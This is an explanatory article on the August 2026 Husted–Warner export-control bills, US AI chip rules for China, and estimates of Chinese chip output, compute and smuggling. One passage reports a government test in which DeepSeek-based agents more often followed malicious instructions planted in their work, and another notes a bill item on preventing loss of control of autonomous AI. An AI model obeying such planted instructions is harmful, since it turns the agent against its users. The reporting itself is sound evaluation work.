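# The Husted–Warner bills of August 2026 on export controls and China's AI

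## How US chip controls work, and what the senators introduced

On 7 August 2026, Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four bills on US export controls and China. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. One bill would require a yearly report on China's artificial intelligence. Another would double the time the government has to bring a case against someone who broke the controls, from five years to ten. The bills would also require a review of US-based companies that belong to blacklisted foreign firms, and let the export-control agency hire up to 25 outside experts at a time.

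The four bills change reporting, time limits, review and staffing. None of them adds a chip to the list of controlled goods or forbids a sale. The executive branch would still decide whether an American company may sell a given chip to a Chinese buyer. IANS, an Indian news agency, described the package on 12 August as "aimed at tightening export controls", which is a fair description of the aim but suggests more than the bills contain.

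Husted, who lost his seat in the November election, is the lead sponsor of all four August bills. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July, his office announced a much wider set of AI bills in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), including one that would require developers of the most advanced models to test them in a secure environment before release. On the day the two senators introduced the August package, Husted also signed on to a Warner bill that would bar certain AI models from use in the federal government (Congressional Record, 2026).

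Husted told reporters that China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit", and said the bills would improve enforcement and protect American companies and workers from espionage. Warner spoke of keeping the American lead in technology and stopping adversaries from turning US inventions against the United States. Neither senator objected, at least in the statements IANS reported, to the chip sales that the Trump administration was then licensing. In another statement, however, Warner's office had called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" and warned that it could leave China ahead in chips, cloud services and the rest of the AI industry. The August bills do not address that dispute, which probably made it easier for a Republican to lead them.

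### The system the bills amend

Three of the four bills concern the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, and issues licences under them. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which President Trump signed that August together with a law on foreign investment. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and until then presidents had kept the controls in force by renewing a declared national emergency every year. Congress passed ECRA as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members often attach other measures because it passes every year.

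ECRA lets the government control an item when it leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country. It also covers some of the help that Americans give to foreign weapons and military intelligence programmes. BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the act and can rewrite without asking Congress. Under the EAR, an item made in a foreign factory can need a US licence if it is made with certain American technology or equipment. The rules can therefore cover chips from Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips but has them made in Taiwan.

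An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. To classify the item, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which defines controlled items by their technical specifications. Any of these four facts can trigger a licence requirement, in which case the exporter applies to BIS. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application and have 30 days to give their views. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees and can eventually reach the president.

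The EAR set the policy officials follow when reviewing license applications. Depending on the item and the buyer, this can be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or "case-by-case" review, which favors neither outcome. The government can therefore open or close a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items. It can also speed up or slow down its reviews. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals for one Nvidia chip.

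Two lists deal with who receives the goods. The Entity List names foreign people, companies and organisations that may threaten US national security, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). For most names on the list, an exporter needs a licence to send anything that falls under the EAR, even goods that others in the same country could buy freely, and BIS often refuses. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

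The Military End User List is separate and narrower. It names companies that BIS has tied to the armed forces of China and a few other countries, and for the Chinese ones the licence requirement covers a set range of items instead of everything under the EAR. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, so an exporter who knows that an unlisted customer is a military end user still needs a licence. How far a listing on either list should extend to companies that the listed firm owns is disputed, and the *ADVERSARIES Act* (2026), the third of the August bills, addresses part of that dispute.

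Someone who breaks these rules can face a civil case, a criminal case or both. BIS opens a civil case with a charging letter and doesn't have to show that the violator meant to break the law. Under ECRA, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licences and ban the violator from exporting, and for a company that depends on foreign sales, the ban may do more harm than the fine. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. A conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The second August bill, the *Ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), would extend the time limit for bringing both kinds of case but leave the penalties unchanged.

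### Why AI chips became the main target

For most of their history, export controls on computing interested mainly specialists. That changed because modern AI needs so much processing power. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes advanced graphics processors from Nvidia and its American rival AMD as the engines of AI systems, used both to train models and to run them afterwards. Compute, the processing capacity available for that work, is also easier to control than the other things an AI laboratory needs, such as research papers and engineers, which cross borders easily. Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can design or make, and nearly all of those companies depend on American technology at some stage of the process.

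On 7 October 2022 BIS acted on that reasoning with rules that required a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send the most capable AI chips to China. The rules also restricted the machines China might use to make its own. The chip rule covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, does about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips.

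Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the processing power but slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally sell both in China. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for link speed, relied on the performance score, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

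So Nvidia built another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit. Its score is only about 2,368, less than half the threshold. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 moves data in and out of memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the much more powerful H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company is running a finished model for users, so the H20 is quite good at this work, which is a growing share of what AI chips do.

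The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence. About three months later, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent.

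BIS wrote the new policy into the EAR in January 2026. Applications for chips below two ceilings, a performance score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is below both, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and exceeds both. By that score, the H200, which the United States was now willing to license, was more than three times as powerful as the chip it had set out to block in 2022. The most advanced chips had also improved greatly since then, so the gap between what China could buy and what American companies used had not closed. Much of the argument over these controls is about whether they should hold China below a fixed level of performance or keep it a fixed distance behind the United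 States.

Every turn in this history came from BIS or the president. Congress supplied the powers in 2018 and set none of the thresholds.

### What Nvidia could sell to China in August 2026, and what changed afterwards

When Husted and Warner introduced their bills, the H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that could legally be exported to China. The H20 could also be sold there under licence, but Blackwell chips could not be sold there at all. Each H200 sale needed a BIS licence. Under the January policy, the exporter had to show that sales to China would not leave American buyers short, and total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of the company's US sales of that chip. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to have safeguards against misuse, including by outsiders using the chips remotely.

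The chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on chips entering the country avoids that ban.

Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that the group of buyers with American licences was growing. But the Chinese government was holding back imports. It let the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and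 Tencent through only in August, under its own import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American allowance was thought to be as much as 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter (late July to late October). But on 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included any such sales, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the shipments had ended. The January policy had not changed. Technopolis News interprets the halt as Nvidia deciding to stop testing Washington's patience. The same article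 notes that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher, Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips. It's hard to tell how much of the trade Nvidia gave up and how much it had already lost.

A larger change in the same week concerned chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent time on a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train its models there over the internet. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, had pointed to this kind of cloud access as a way round the controls. The older rules were based mainly on where a chip was going and who would own it, which in this example would be Malaysia and a Malaysian firm.

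The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion (controlled items reaching buyers or countries they were not licensed for). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

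Technopolis News cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. If that is even roughly right, the rented chips mattered far more than the licensed H200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, even though BIS is the agency that is supposed to have the expertise. The August bills would give BIS more staff, time and work, and are based on the assumption that export-control policy will still be made there.

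### The four bills by number

The Congressional Record lists the bills as S. 5379 to S. 5382. It gives no short titles, but it describes S. 5381 in one line as a study of the dangers of foreign adversaries' access to controlled goods inside the country, which matches the opening of the ADVERSARIES Act. The first three bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) went to the Foreign Relations Committee. IANS reports that all four have companion bills in the House of Representatives.

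The text requires BIS to complete the ADVERSARIES review within 90 days, although IANS wrote that the review would begin in that time. The *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) requires BIS only to report to Congress, though BIS "may" also study its gaps in expertise and "may" appoint experts. All the deadlines below run from the day a bill becomes law. In the table, "affiliate" means a company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

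| Bill | What it orders | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5379, BIS STRENGTH Act | Allows up to 25 outside experts at a time; requires reports on skill gaps and hiring | The head of BIS | First report within 180 days, then yearly |
| S. 5380, ten-year limit | Gives the government ten years to start civil and criminal cases under ECRA | No one; BIS and prosecutors gain time | None |
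| S. 5381, ADVERSARIES Act | A review of whether US-based affiliates of listed companies can get items their parents can't, and of risks from communications technology under foreign adversaries' control | BIS, through its office for information and communications technology | Review complete within 90 days; results to Congress within 30 days after that |
| S. 5382, China AI Power Report Act | A report on China's advanced AI capabilities and supply chains | The secretaries of commerce and state | First report within 180 days, then yearly for three years |

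## The China AI Power Report Act: a yearly account of China's AI

S. 5382 would require the secretaries of commerce and state to tell Congress what the US government knows about Chinese AI and where China gets the chips for it. They would submit one report in the first 180 days and three more at yearly intervals.

The Senate text requires the two secretaries to consult the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the White House science office. The report goes to seven congressional committees, four in the Senate and three in the House. Within 90 days of sending it, the secretaries must give those committees a classified and an unclassified briefing. Sixteen numbered assessments take up most of the bill's 28 pages.

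| Items | Subject | Some of what the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chips | Speed, memory, cost and yearly output of Chinese designs |
| 2, 3 | Factories for logic and memory chips | Monthly capacity, yield, and the origin of the equipment |
| 4, 5 | Chipmaking tools and design software | Output and quality of 14 classes of equipment; gaps between Chinese and foreign software |
| 6, 7, 11 | Models, research and applications | Model abilities, training compute, use by the Chinese military, copying of foreign models |
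| 8 | Funding | Spending at every level of government, subsidies, foreign investment |
| 9, 14, 15 | Compute | The total in China, use of data centres abroad, and diverted chips |
| 10 | Humanoid robots | Output, price, parts, and how far the robots act on their own |
| 12, 13 | Regulation and standards | Limits on Chinese developers; Chinese influence on technical standards abroad |
| 16 | US export controls | How well they work, loopholes, and recommendations |

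### What the chip figures would measure

The first five items cover the AI chip supply chain, and the bill names many of the companies involved. They include the chip designers Huawei and Cambricon, the leading Chinese contract manufacturer SMIC, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

For each chip, the report must give its "total processing power", which appears to mean the performance score in BIS's rules. It must also give operations per second at each relevant level of precision, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Under BIS's formula, both speeds give a score of about 8,000, roughly half that of Nvidia's H200.

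The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology, and it largely determines how many transistors fit in a given area. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits about 113 million into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects land at random, the yield is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the chip's area, so large chips have much lower yields than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of only 12 percent.

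Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the phone example, 35 percent of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. A committee that knew only how many wafers SMIC processed could therefore misjudge how many chips SMIC made by a factor of two or more.

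The H20 is good at running finished models because of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) over and over, and a fast processor may spend much of its time waiting for them. So the best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. China makes little HBM. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for reading prompts and another with HBM for writing answers. The third item therefore requires the report to give the generation and stack height of the best Chinese HBM, along with the factories' yield and monthly capacity.

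Figures for single chips can also mislead, so the bill covers whole servers and the software that runs on them. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384, against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, so it went back to Nvidia.

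The secretaries must report where the factories' equipment came from and which export-control rules applied when the factories bought it. This could be one of the more useful parts of the bill, because a machine that SMIC bought legally before a rule took effect calls for a different remedy from one that arrived last year through a front company.

### Models, robots and loss of control

The sixth item lets the secretaries choose which Chinese models matter most to US national security, and lists 14 things they must establish about each. The list includes ordinary measures, such as benchmark scores and the amount of compute used in training, and some that are less expected in a bill about export controls. The secretaries must evaluate whether a model has advanced skills in cyberattack, an advanced understanding of biology and virology, and the ability to "substantially automate or accelerate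 artificial intelligence research". They must then compare it with the best American models.

The last of these abilities is relevant to the rest of the report because if a model could do much of an AI researcher's work, compute would partly replace researchers, and the number of chips in China would matter even more than it does now.

The government could run these tests better on some models than on others. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so American evaluators can test them without the developer's help. The bill adds a check on the files and on how following the developer's installation instructions affects a user's security. Husted had pressed the commerce secretary about Chinese open-source AI in an earlier letter, which Quiver Quantitative's *Senator Jon Husted Leads Call to Commerce Secretary for Protection* summarises. With a closed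 model, outsiders can usually test only the service the company offers. The bill also requires information about which chips trained a model and who sold them, which evaluators cannot learn from either kind of model.

The Commerce Department has done some of this work before. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models against American ones. The American models performed better, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is another of the 14 points in the bill.

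The bill has a separate item on humanoid robots, which names Unitree and Fourier. The secretaries must find out how many robots China makes, what they cost, where their chips and motors come from, and whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model controls them. The bill also requires figures on the Chinese military's use of the robots and their spread to other countries.

The twelfth item, on Chinese regulation, covers China's attempts to assess and reduce dangers from advanced AI, "including efforts to prevent loss of control from autonomous artificial intelligence systems". Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Most of the bill treats Chinese progress as a threat to the United States, but loss of control would threaten both countries. Members of Congress could cite the findings as grounds for talks with Beijing or as evidence that Chinese developers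 are careless. The item also covers the Party's efforts to avoid being surprised by AI, for example by making developers disclose information or hand over models.

### How many AI chips China makes

Outside researchers have already estimated several of the quantities in the bill. In 2025, American officials thought that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. Part of the difference is probably that the officials and Epoch AI counted different things. Many of Huawei's chips that year contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained in breach of the controls, and the officials may have counted only chips that China could make by itself. The bill would require the government to distinguish between these two kinds of chips, since it covers both the number of chips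 and the factories that made them.

For 2026, Epoch's central estimate is 1.5 million Huawei chips. Epoch reached it by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory, which Chinese companies can make in quantity
- 430,000 older chips with foreign HBM, mostly from Huawei's stockpile
- 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM
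- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled HBM

The last figure is very uncertain. Epoch inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative".

The estimate also shows why the bill requires the secretaries to set Chinese figures beside American and partner ones wherever they can. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, but less than 4 percent as much compute. Researchers usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

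The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate. In congressional testimony, Feith cited its range for Huawei's 2026 output, which is equivalent in computing power to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million for the United States. The institute counts all American production, while Epoch counts only Nvidia's, and the two groups use different reference chips. Both find a very large gap, but their estimates don't establish Huawei's output to within a factor of two.

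Forecasts differ depending on which part of the supply chain the forecaster expects to run short. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it calls a conservative estimate. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. Epoch agrees that memory is now the tighter limit, and estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The production projections in the first item would therefore depend heavily on the memory figures in the third.

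### How much compute China has

The fullest public count of China's total compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk by its analyst Aqib Zakaria. Zakaria added up chips from every source and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
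|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and sold special chip models to China. For Chinese chips, Zakaria relied on shipment estimates and company documents. The figure for rented compute is based on known or reported data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. It is the largest of the four figures and probably the least reliable. All four American cloud companies that Zakaria asked declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

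Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, used the opposite method, estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare figures until they had finished, but Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Customs records offer another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Zakaria's total, excluding rented compute, is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the roughly 20 million in the world by Epoch's count, so the two estimates are fairly close.

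They are less independent than that might suggest, because Zakaria took many of the chip counts from Epoch. Economists at the Federal Reserve also used Epoch's data on computing clusters, and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure is hard to see (Federal Reserve 2026, note to charts). An error in Epoch's data can therefore spread to other estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction to its figures on who owns the world's chips. Epoch's staff had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of Zakaria's estimate for the whole of China.

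A government count would have better sources. BIS has licence applications, the intelligence agencies collect their own information, and a cloud company may find it harder to refuse a cabinet secretary than a newsletter. But the secretaries would still have to decide what counts as Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them, even if another company rents them. S. 5382 separately requires the total compute "in the PRC", an analysis of the five most capable Chinese "entities", and an assessment of remote access. If ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia, the chips it uses could fall under the second and third items but not the first. Unless the secretaries say which definition they use, readers may count some chips twice.

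Units are another source of confusion. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's figure for chips inside China, if the operations are 16-bit, but only 800,000 if they are 8-bit.

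### How many diverted chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling depend on what journalists and investigators happen to find. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, drew on press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. The study estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

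Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways and combined the results.

The first way starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. These allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced the figure to allow for false claims and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. It assumed that investigators catch between 10 and 80 percent of the total, with 25 percent as the middle value. The result was about 530,000.

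The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It made similar assumptions for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was about 700,000.

The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was to be expected. Both also draw on some of the same press reports. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that in one of them nothing went to China. News of a single criminal case likewise raised Zakaria's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Epoch's dealer model and Zakaria's smuggling figures also both build on CNAS's work, so their estimates are partly revisions of CNAS's.

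Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, although it doesn't show which chips the servers contained.

### The share that comes from diverted chips

The fifteenth item requires the secretaries to estimate what percentage of China's total compute comes from diverted American chips. The published estimates are enough to attempt the calculation. For compute inside China,

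share = diverted ÷ (diverted + legal imports + Chinese-made).

Diverted chips count toward both the numerator and the denominator, so dividing the low estimate for smuggling by the high estimate for China's total, or the reverse, would combine figures that can't both be true.

Zakaria's central estimates give a smuggled share of 452,000 ÷ (452,000 + 460,000 + 904,000), or 25 percent. The lowest share comes from using the bottom of the smuggling range and the top of the other two, and the highest comes from the opposite. Epoch does not publish the same breakdown, but it says about 300,000 H100-equivalents would be a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources.

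| Estimate | Diverted | Other compute in China | Diverted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, lowest | 193,500 | 1,670,000 | 10% |
| ChinaTalk, central | 452,000 | 1,364,000 | 25% |
| ChinaTalk, highest | 1,345,000 | 955,000 | 58% |
| Epoch AI, low | 290,000 | about 1,200,000 | 19% |
| Epoch AI, central | 660,000 | about 1,200,000 | 35% |
| Epoch AI, high | 1,600,000 | about 1,200,000 | 57% |

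So the answer could be anything from a tenth to well over half. The outer ChinaTalk figures are somewhat too extreme, because they would be right only if every estimate were off in the direction that moves the result furthest. But even the central estimates differ by ten percentage points.

The smuggled share of China's compute also depends on how total compute is defined. Including compute that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers Zakaria's central estimate from 25 percent to 16, with a range of 5 to 46 percent. The choice of unit has a similar effect. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would lower the central estimate from 25 percent to about 15.

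These differences affect policy. If diverted chips supply a tenth of China's compute, better enforcement would have a modest effect, and Congress might care more about licensed sales or rented data centres. If they supply more than half, enforcement is the main problem. S. 5382 requires a percentage but does not require the secretaries to give a range, explain their method or say what they included. Adding those requirements would take a sentence or two and would probably improve the report more than several of the 16 items do.

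### The House text

Delegate James Moylan, a Republican from Guam, introduced H.R. 6275 in November 2025 with Representatives Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The bill has the same name as S. 5382 and nearly the same 16 items, including the tests of cyber, biology and research skills and the passage on loss of control. It has gone further than the Senate bill, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in January 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act*). In June, Moylan offered the text again as an amendment to the NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

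The House and Senate texts differ mainly in who writes the report. Under the House text, the commerce secretary writes it alone, in consultation with several officials, including the secretary of state. It sends the report to two committees instead of seven and requires no briefing. It also opens with a statement that export controls must be "dynamic and adaptive", which the Senate text omits.

Making the State Department a joint author slows the report, because two departments have to agree on every finding. But the sixteenth item requires an assessment of how well US export controls work, and Commerce runs those controls, so under the House text it would be assessing its own work. The State Department votes on some export-control decisions, so it isn't neutral either, but it could at least object to a flattering account.

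Some smaller changes in the Senate text make the task harder. The House text covers "leading" chip designers, factories and toolmakers. The Senate text drops "leading" each time, so read literally it covers every Chinese factory that makes logic chips for advanced AI. But the Senate drafters added a clause requiring the secretaries to use existing intelligence and other government work as far as they can, to avoid duplication.

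### Can the secretaries write it in 180 days?

The secretaries could not report everything the bill requires, at least not well. They would have to give the country of origin and supplier of "each piece" of equipment that Chinese factories use to make advanced logic chips or HBM. A modern chip factory has many machines, and SMIC has good reason to hide where they came from. For each important model, the secretaries must also estimate how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) it handles worldwide, and on whose chips. Even an open-weight model's developer may not know this, since anyone can run a copy. The bill provides no extra money for the work.

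But the bill gives the secretaries several ways to make the work manageable. They choose which models to cover. They must give priority to chips, chipmaking equipment and technology that could support the most advanced systems, so the sections on standards and robots can be short. They may draw on companies, universities, national laboratories and "relevant media outlets". The clause on existing work could save the most time, because the intelligence agencies presumably follow SMIC and Huawei already. Overlapping reports would also help if Congress ordered them. One House proposal, summarised in Congress Docket's *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China*, would give the Armed Services committees their own yearly account of Chinese chipmaking for several years.

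A good first report would probably be strong on chips and compute and thin on much else. Later editions should be easier, since the questions stay the same. The yearly schedule could be a bigger weakness than the first deadline. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new AI compute sold worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about two and a half times a year. A figure for last year's Chinese output could be well out of date before the next report arrives.

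### How much would be public?

The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The public part must state how many AI chips China's leading companies made in the previous year, how many they will probably make in the next and in which factories, and how far Chinese chips, models, chipmaking equipment and humanoid robots have spread to other countries.

The list omits China's total compute, the share from diverted chips and the assessment of how well the controls work, which are among the most important figures in the argument over export controls. The secretaries could put any of these in the annex, where members of the seven committees could read them, but researchers couldn't check them and most voters would never hear of them. The Senate text also limits what must be published on the three public subjects, to protect classified information and "sources and methods". The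 House text has no such limit, so on this point it would give the public a firmer right to the numbers.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. A precise yield for one SMIC factory could reveal that the United States has a source inside it, but a national total with a wide range reveals much less, and outsiders have already published several such estimates. If the government's estimate of diverted chips were close to Epoch's, Beijing would learn little from seeing it. If it were very different, the public debate would be relying on a wrong number, which is a reason to publish at least the range.

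### What a report could change

The secretaries would have to recommend changes to the law and to BIS's rules, but Congress could ignore the recommendations and BIS could go on licensing chips as before. The bill sets no penalty for a late report.

Supporters reply that the debate lacks agreed facts. *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), an endorsement by the foreign-policy advocacy group FDD Action, argues that officials now make major decisions about export controls "without adequate information" and that a yearly report would give Congress and the executive branch a common starting point.

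A dispute over the H200 shows how an official estimate of China's chip output could help. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from FDD Action, cites a warning by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The claim depends almost entirely on how many chips China can make. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 3 million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at Epoch's 2026 estimate. If Huawei could make four times as many chips as American officials believed, as may have happened in 2025, the sale would look less important. An official estimate would make it harder for either side to choose whichever number suited its case, though it wouldn't settle whether to allow the sale.

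That benefit depends on the estimate being honest. An administration that wanted to sell more chips would have a reason to exaggerate China's production, since a China that can supply itself gains less from American chips. One that wanted tighter controls might understate it. Outside researchers could expose a badly distorted figure for chip output because they have their own estimates. A distorted figure for the diverted share would be much harder to expose, since almost any answer between 10 and 58 percent has some published support.

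## The ten-year limit for export-control cases

The government can punish people who divert chips to China only if it starts a case within five years of the violation. S. 5380 would extend that limit to ten years.

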